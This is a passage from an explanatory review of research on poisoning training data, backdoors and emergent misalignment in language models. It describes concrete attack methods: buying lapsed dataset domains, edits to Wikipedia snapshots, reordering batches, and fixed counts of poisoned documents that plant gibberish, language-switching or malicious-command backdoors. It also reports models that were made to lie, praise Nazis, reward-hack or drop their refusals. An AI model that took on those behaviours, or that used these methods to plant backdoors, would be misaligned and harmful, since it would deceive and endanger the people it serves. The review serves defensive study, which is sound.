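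Their explanation is that some images already lie close to the boundary between classes, so a small push can move them across. To measure this without running an attack, they trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly, over all networks and all 40 passes through the data. Attacks on the 50 aeroplanes most often classified correctly succeeded 47.28% of the time, against 93.83% for the 50 least often classified correctly. Shafahi and colleagues had found a similar but smaller difference with feature collision, which succeeded 70% of the time on the aeroplanes that the model classified least confidently and 53% on random ones.

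The gap in the newer experiment may be somewhat too large. Clean models usually get some of the low-scoring images wrong anyway, and an attack would count as successful even if a clean model already gave the attacker's chosen label. Xu and colleagues removed such cases from a later analysis (1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label), but they don't mention doing so for this comparison.

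Poisoning more of the data did not remove the difference between hard and easy targets. In a test with ten of each, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on the hard targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%, while attacks on the easy ones succeeded 70% of the time at 0.1%. Success also depended on the chosen wrong label. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. The researchers could partly predict this from how far a clean model's parameters must move in one step along the gradient of the chosen error before the prediction changes.

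The score based on clean training is better at separating extremes than at ranking typical images. Across 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score did not consistently predict difficulty, and in one comparison the targets it rated as easy were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on this dataset had too few images per class to learn stable predictions.

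The average rate may therefore greatly overstate an attacker's chance of getting one particular bag through. An attacker who can choose among many bags can beat the average by picking an easy one.

### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker can also influence training without altering any example. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) did this in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* by interfering with how training drew its batches of labeled images.

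The order of training examples matters because each step changes the later gradients. Take f(x) = wx again, with w = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. Example A has x = 1 and y = 1, and example B has x = 2 and y = 0. Training on A and then B moves w to 0.2 and then to 0.04. Training on B first leaves w at 0, and A then moves it to 0.2. The effect of order is small when the learning rate is small, because it appears only in terms that contain the learning rate squared or higher powers. Random ordering normally stops these effects from building up in one direction.

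The attacker needs control over part of the system that delivers the data, such as the disk, the storage manager or the software that samples examples. This requires a much deeper intrusion than posting images online, but not access to the model or advance knowledge of the dataset. Shumailov and colleagues trained a stand-in model on the batches as they passed through and used its losses to decide the new order.

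Reordering the batches without changing their contents reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 90% to 78–80% in the main experiment, but had almost no effect on a news classifier. Sorting individual images into new batches by their loss did far more damage, because such batches no longer resemble the dataset as a whole. The image classifiers then performed about as well as guessing for almost all of the remaining training.

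Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only unaltered images, with a method similar to gradient matching. They chose ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images carrying the trigger, and fed those to the model instead. This goes beyond reordering because the attacker repeats some images and leaves others out.

With a trigger pattern covering the whole image and full access to the model, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images on average, compared with over 99% when the researchers put the trigger in the training data. Without access to the model, the average was between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. A trigger made of white lines, which covered less of the image, worked on at most 34% of test images even with full access, compared with about 10% for guessing.

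Inspecting the stored dataset would reveal nothing wrong in any of these cases, and deleting examples would leave the attacker in control of the batches. Shumailov and colleagues instead want developers to be able to show the source of the randomness that selects their batches.

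## How many bad examples are needed, and what clean data does to them

An attacker who controls the order of the batches has already broken into the training system. Most outsiders can only put material where a developer might collect it, and they cannot control how much clean data surrounds it. The danger to large models therefore depends on whether a few bad examples can affect a model trained on billions of good ones.

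### How outsiders' data gets into training sets

Most poisoning research assumes an attacker can already alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could do this and found two ways.

The first exists because many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list, and gets whatever is at the address by then. Some addresses are on domains that have since lapsed. In 2023, an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

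The second route is through sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If a snapshot includes a bad edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

An attacker can poison a model by changing only the images in its training data, not the captions. In one experiment, researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

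The researchers searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the first route and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded image with a digital fingerprint of the original. The checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as by being resized. For snapshots, the researchers recommended randomizing the timing, or adding a delay so that moderators have time to undo bad edits. Neither fix stops someone who publishes bad material before the maintainers first collect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies one way of doing this, through comments in public online discussions.

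### 250 documents at every model size

In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Larger datasets protect a model only if a successful attack needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. Earlier pretraining experiments set the amount of bad data as a share of the total, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), this would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

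Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of compute, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each. Training each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds produced 72 models.

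The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

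In the main series, larger models were trained on larger datasets. A larger model can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the extra clean data. The additional runs on the two smaller models help to rule this out, because the attack worked about equally well when the amount of clean data varied fourfold and each model's size stayed the same.

### Why the number matters more than the share

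Training in batches explains part of this result. Adding clean documents adds steps that don't include a given poisoned document, but it doesn't reduce that document's weight in the step that does. The added steps are also unlikely to undo what the model learned from the poisoned document, because clean documents don't contain the trigger and training on them does little to change what the model does after it.

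The share of bad examples matters when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, because clean and bad examples then affect the same answers. If the earlier one-parameter model f(x) = wx is trained with x = 1 throughout, and a share ε of the examples has y = −1 while the rest have y = 1, training settles at the mean label, 1 − 2ε. The loss on a clean example is 4ε², which is 0.04 when 10% of the examples are bad and 0.0004 when 1% are.

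Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining tokens. Perplexity on clean text rose approximately as C × εᵃ relative to a matched clean model, where C and a depended on model size and training time. They prove that a is generally 2, as in the example above, if the loss changes smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, but in their language models a was not a whole number. They suggest the reason is that rare examples carry much of the useful signal, and show that such data can produce fractional exponents in a simplified regression.

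It is less clear why 100 documents failed, but a smaller experiment by Souly and colleagues gives a clue. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. But when the researchers packed the poisoned examples more densely into each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor.

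With batches of 1,024, for instance, 1,000 poisoned examples could make up a tenth of each of about ten batches, or half of each of about two. Their total weight is the same either way, but training recalculates the gradient about ten times in the first case and twice in the second. Souly and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a backdoor requires a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. That would fit the failure with 100 documents, which provide at most 100 such steps in one pass, but they tested no document counts between 100 and 250.

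### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The formula they fitted to these results implies that an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

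They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for over 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The number needed varied with the training settings. In datasets of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number from 20 to 90.

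Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 more steps, at a pace that depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero. Clean examples that targeted the backdoor's behaviour worked much faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%, but a developer can choose such examples only after learning what the backdoor does.

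### Backdoors that do more than produce gibberish

Backdoors that produce gibberish are convenient to study because researchers can test for them during pretraining. But they are weak evidence about more dangerous backdoors, since almost any breakdown in the output counts as success. Souly and colleagues also did not put their 72 models through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

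Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful action instead. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including documents that linked a trigger to a malicious command. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned and the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The larger models were therefore more vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents.

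With a rare string as the trigger, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for this trigger, using one run per setting. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that the gibberish backdoor needed, it worked on 1.4%, so the 250 figure doesn't carry over to every behaviour. The 1.4% may be imprecise, since a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%.

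The evidence on whether larger models retain more of the effect of poisoning is mixed. The study of online discussions tested poisoned data meant to make models prefer one named entity over another. In its smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference from 55.3% to 73.9%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 58.3%. After fine-tuning on instructions, about 40% of the shift remained in this model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger agents, by contrast, kept more of the effect than smaller ones. One possible reason for the difference is that clean fine-tuning can change a general preference directly but seldom changes the response to a trigger.

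### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In these experiments, extra clean data weakened a backdoor or made little difference. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but models can still pick up a trait from such data, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was Michael. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users or for no specific user. A new copy fine-tuned on this mix answered 72.0%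 of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

Longer training doesn't explain the change, since a copy trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the mixture, still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%. The name was also essential. Removing all names from the data in nine versions of the experiment gave a rate of 0% in every one, including versions that had exceeded 90% with the names.

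They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A second set of runs gave 36.7% at the same share, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain.

In the next experiment, the trait is visible in the data. In the poisoned examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird species and got a name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. In the clean examples, users called James and Alice got names still in use. After fine-tuning on 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions in a nineteenth-century persona 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, it did so 71.9% of the time.

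Another language model judged these answers, and it was lenient: when people checked 220 answers it had counted as positive in runs on a different model, they found a coherent persona in 55.5%. The rise also coincided with longer training, but runs with a fixed total of 5,000 examples avoid that problem. In those runs, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 39% to 61% of its answers to Michael when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, and in at most 4.9% when all of them were.

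The effect was smaller when Clarke and colleagues tested emergent misalignment. Their bad examples showed reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated grading criterion without doing the task properly. Each came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model won't show it elsewhere. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction.

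When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%, but it was 4.5% under the normal instruction. These figures come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run, which inflates them slightly. A model trained only on clean examples gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time, measured the same way.

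The effect also occurred in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its training set contained 500 poisoned images, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%, while the network classified at most 0.3% of digits without the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 more clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate for patched digits to 6.2%. The number of training steps was the same throughout, so the network saw each poisoned digit about 38 times without the added digits and only 8 times with them.

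After training without the clean digits, the network classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. This suggests that it had mostly linked the label 7 to the shapes of these digits. Clean digits with the same shapes apparently contradicted that link but left the one between the patch and the 7 intact.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues propose a ridge regression as a simple model of the effect. This is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their version has one feature for the training task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger:

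prediction = t × task + g × trigger.

The fitted weights t and g minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ(t² + g²), where λ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ = 1 and 100 poisoned examples each have task = 1, trigger = 0.3 and a target of 1, meaning that the trait is fully present. The trigger feature is smaller because a name is a small part of a prompt. The best weights are t = 0.909 and g = 0.273, which predict 0.99 on the poisoned examples. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the prediction for it is only 0.3 × 0.273, or about 0.08.

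The penalty favours the task because the larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same prediction. Without a penalty, gradient descent starting from zero weights would divide the prediction between the two features in the same way, since each step changes the weights in proportion to their features.

Suppose the training set also includes 900 clean examples with task = 1, trigger = 0 and a target of 0. Any weight on the task causes an error on all 900, so t falls to 0.011. To fit the poisoned examples, g has to rise to 2.967, and the trigger alone now predicts about 0.89.

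For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears with the trigger alone is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where a is λ divided by the square of the task feature and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. In the illustration, a = 1, c ≈ 11.1 and q = 1. The table keeps these values and a total of 1,000 examples.

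| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Prediction from the trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.08 |

This reproduces the rise and fall in the German experiment. It also fits the finding that unrelated clean data (q = 0) doesn't make the poison more effective. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. A minimum amount of poison is also necessary, however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German at about 500 poisoned lists, and 400 had no effect.

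Other results don't fit the formula. According to it, poisoned examples alone never produce much of the trait, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. The formula also has no term for batches, yet with only 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. That threshold can't be general, since Souly and colleagues' largest model learned its backdoor from about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

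The optimiser matters too. The main language-model experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. With plain stochastic gradient descent, Gemma never answered in German, and Qwen3-8B showed the nineteenth-century persona about equally often with and without Michael's name. Those runs may have been too short. Clarke and colleagues call their regression a simplified hypothesis, and they haven't tested the effect in pretraining or in large models.

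Training on examples of risky financial advice alone made Qwen3-8B misaligned. When those examples carried a trigger, adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with that trigger.

The regression may explain why Souly and colleagues saw no such strengthening. Their fine-tuning datasets always contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and those without it were followed by refusals. They varied only the amount of harmless instruction data. In pretraining, even the smallest dataset was full of ordinary text without the trigger. In both settings, the model already had enough examples without the trigger to contrast with the poisoned ones, so more clean data could add little.

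These results complicate the idea that an example is responsible for a behaviour if removing it would weaken the behaviour. In the illustration, deleting the 100 poisoned examples removes the backdoor, but deleting the 900 clean ones also weakens it, from 0.89 to 0.08. By that definition the clean examples are partly responsible, even though they are all correct. An example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset, so a filter that judges each example separately can miss that effect.

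## Harmful behaviour from data with no attacker or no visible fault

A change that lowers the loss on one narrow task can make a model behave harmfully far outside that task, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for these holes, and the answers didn't warn about them. Although the data was all about code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

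The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The second control shows that the effect depended on the user's request as well as on the insecure code. The researchers hypothesised that an insecure answer to a legitimate request doesn't imply malice.

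The educational framing was less protective than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the educational dataset and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the class framing, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3% after training on the educational data.

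Mixing in harmless conversations hid the problem in a similar way. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The format of the training data had become something like a trigger, although nobody had put one there deliberately.

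### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it.

They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice could lower the loss by changing only what the model writes about cars, or by strengthening a character that already gives bad advice. Strengthening that character would change the model's answers on every subject where the character would behave differently. Similarly, the regression with two features relied mostly on the feature that needed the smaller change in weight.

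Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. From 2.1 million components, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers. One of the most effective components responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

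The researchers also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave each answer only a score. Rewarding bad answers again produced broad misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so this suggests training drew on something already in the model. In their written reasoning, some of these models referred to themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

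Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended the evidence to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening a single component in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining, but a document can activate a component without having helped to create it.

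Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model acquires a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which usually makes a correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

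Li and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as programming tasks, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They then extracted the direction in activation space that distinguished misaligned answers in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%.

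These results are evidence against a single evil persona that is equally strong in every context and the same in every misaligned model. They are compatible with a weaker version of the explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens one or more existing personas mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas".

### How robust the effect is

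Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. However, insecure code seems a relatively weak cause. Wang and colleagues found less misalignment from code than from bad advice, and Li and colleagues produced the effect with bad advice in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

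Misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it became statistically detectable, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. Smaller changes may begin earlier, since Wang and colleagues saw their toxic-persona component rise when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied whether the effect is reversible. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, only 40 sound examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset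 of misalignment to an abrupt change in the model's weights, but the two did not reliably coincide in this study.

This casts more doubt on quick cures and that internal warning sign than on the effect itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They used only one model and mostly one dataset. Measurement remains a problem for all of this work. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

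### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, the effect behind the German answers in the previous section, comes from training examples that look harmless, whereas a careful reader can see that the examples in emergent misalignment are bad. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student still acquired the preference. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way.

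Clarke and colleagues show lists from the German experiment. One from the German-speaking teacher begins 753, 918, 426, and one from the unmodified model begins 214, 753, 682. A reader could not tell which model produced which list.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, d, towards the trait. The student then trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of those outputs changes when each parameter changes. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, one gradient step with learning rate η moves it by

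s ≈ η × JᵀJd.

The dot product of the two steps shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

d · s ≈ η × ‖Jd‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves against the teacher's step. The dot product is zero only if the teacher's step didn't change the outputs. Since d was a gradient step that lowered the loss on the trait, a small student step with a positive dot product also lowers that loss, whatever the inputs were.

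Suppose a model has two parameters, p and q, which both start at 0. Its score on the trait is p, and its output on an unrelated task is p + q. Training the teacher on the trait raises p to 0.2, so its unrelated output also rises to 0.2. A student with the same starting parameters is then trained only to match that output. Each step changes both parameters equally, so the student ends at p = q = 0.1, and its trait score rises from 0 to 0.1. A student that starts at p = 0 and q = 0.5 has an output of 0.5, so training it to match 0.2 lowers both parameters. It ends at p = −0.15 and q = 0.35, which means its trait score falls.

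The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, that the change in the teacher is small, and that the student takes a small step. It doesn't guarantee that the effect is large or that the two directions stay aligned over many steps.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this last point in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had no role in the task. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, such outputs change during training only because they share the network's inner layers. A student network with the same starting parameters then learned to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits, it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

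On 78% of the student's training steps, its gradient pointed partly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that part of the gradient at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student's ability to recognize digits therefore came entirely from many tiny updates in a consistent direction.

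Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that transfer becomes less reliable when the teacher moves far from the starting point. It also depends on which outputs the student sees. In one test, a teacher network had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. A small fully connected student picked up about 41% of the confusion, but convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none.

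Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer without one in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They tested whether animal preferences passed between small language models, comparing students with controls that had learned from unbiased teachers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

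Tang and colleagues also found that how often each number appears in the teacher's lists can carry part of the preference. They replaced the lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another open family. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers, which preserves their frequencies, largely destroyed the effect, so the carrier probably differs between models.

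The role of the training method is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent or when training updated all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed transfer under both conditions at once, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

Fine-tuning a model on false answers can cause broad misalignment even when the answers are harmless to a reader. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated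 questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict with the model's beliefs. They measured belief partly by the probability the model gave each answer in multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers to open-ended questions but still favoured the true ones in multiple choice. The less it had favoured a wrong answer before training, the more misaligned it became. This experiment can't fully separate the effects of disbelief and wrongness, because the most absurd answers were also the least believed.

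A second experiment kept the false claims the same and changed the instructions used to generate the data. For each of 12 recent events, the researchers had a model write answers that asserted a false outcome. One set of instructions only told the model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so only the questions and answers remained.

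The version based on a coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to measure how strongly the model still represented the true outcome as true. Excluding one exception, this measure correlated at 0.96 with misalignment across models trained on the first version. The two versions also differ in wording, so the result supports the belief explanation but does not prove it.

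The researchers warn that routine updates could have the same effect, because a recently changed fact also contradicts what the model learned earlier. They have not tested this with true updates about events after the model's training cutoff.

### Losing refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Correct and harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for harmless examples whose gradients or activations most resembled those of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, a chat model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on random ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

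Later results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning usually has a smaller effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design. They also saw some deterioration after training on secure code, so they counted only the additional harm from insecure code as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written text.

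A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a standard test of harmful requests even when their model had become misaligned, so testing for one problem can miss the other.

### What an investigator would have to examine

With insecure code or bad medical advice, the fault lies in individual examples, and a reader or an automatic filter can often find it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two filters, which flagged 76–99% of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. The educational control shows that a filter must check the request as well as the answer. Finding the bad examples doesn't show which ones matter most. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that bad examples contribute unequally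 and that the most influential ones differ between models.

In subliminal learning, an investigator would find no evidence of the teacher model's trait in any single list of numbers. They could compare number frequencies across the whole dataset with those from an unmodified copy of the teacher, but would first need to know which model generated the data. Investigators may therefore learn more from a record of where the data came from than from reading the data.

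When training contradicts a model's beliefs, the harm depends on both the data and the model, so the same examples could harm one model and not another. The two filters flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. A check based on the model's activations detected the falsehood but gave similar readings for the two versions of each false fact, although one version caused more misalignment. The two versions differed in how far the model still represented the true outcome as true after fine-tuning, which nobody can measure before training.

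## Screening training data for suspicious examples

Statistical filters rely on the assumption that bad examples are unusual, while content filters rely on the assumption that a careful reader could recognise them. When the assumption is wrong, a filter can remove clean data and leave the poisoned examples in.

### Removing outliers

The simplest filters measure how far each example lies from others with the same label and discard the furthest. The reasoning is that poison must look different from clean data to change the model much. In the BadGD illustration, for example, nine clean examples have x = 1 and the added one has x = −9, so the mean is 0. The clean examples lie at a distance of 1 from the mean and the added one at a distance of 9.

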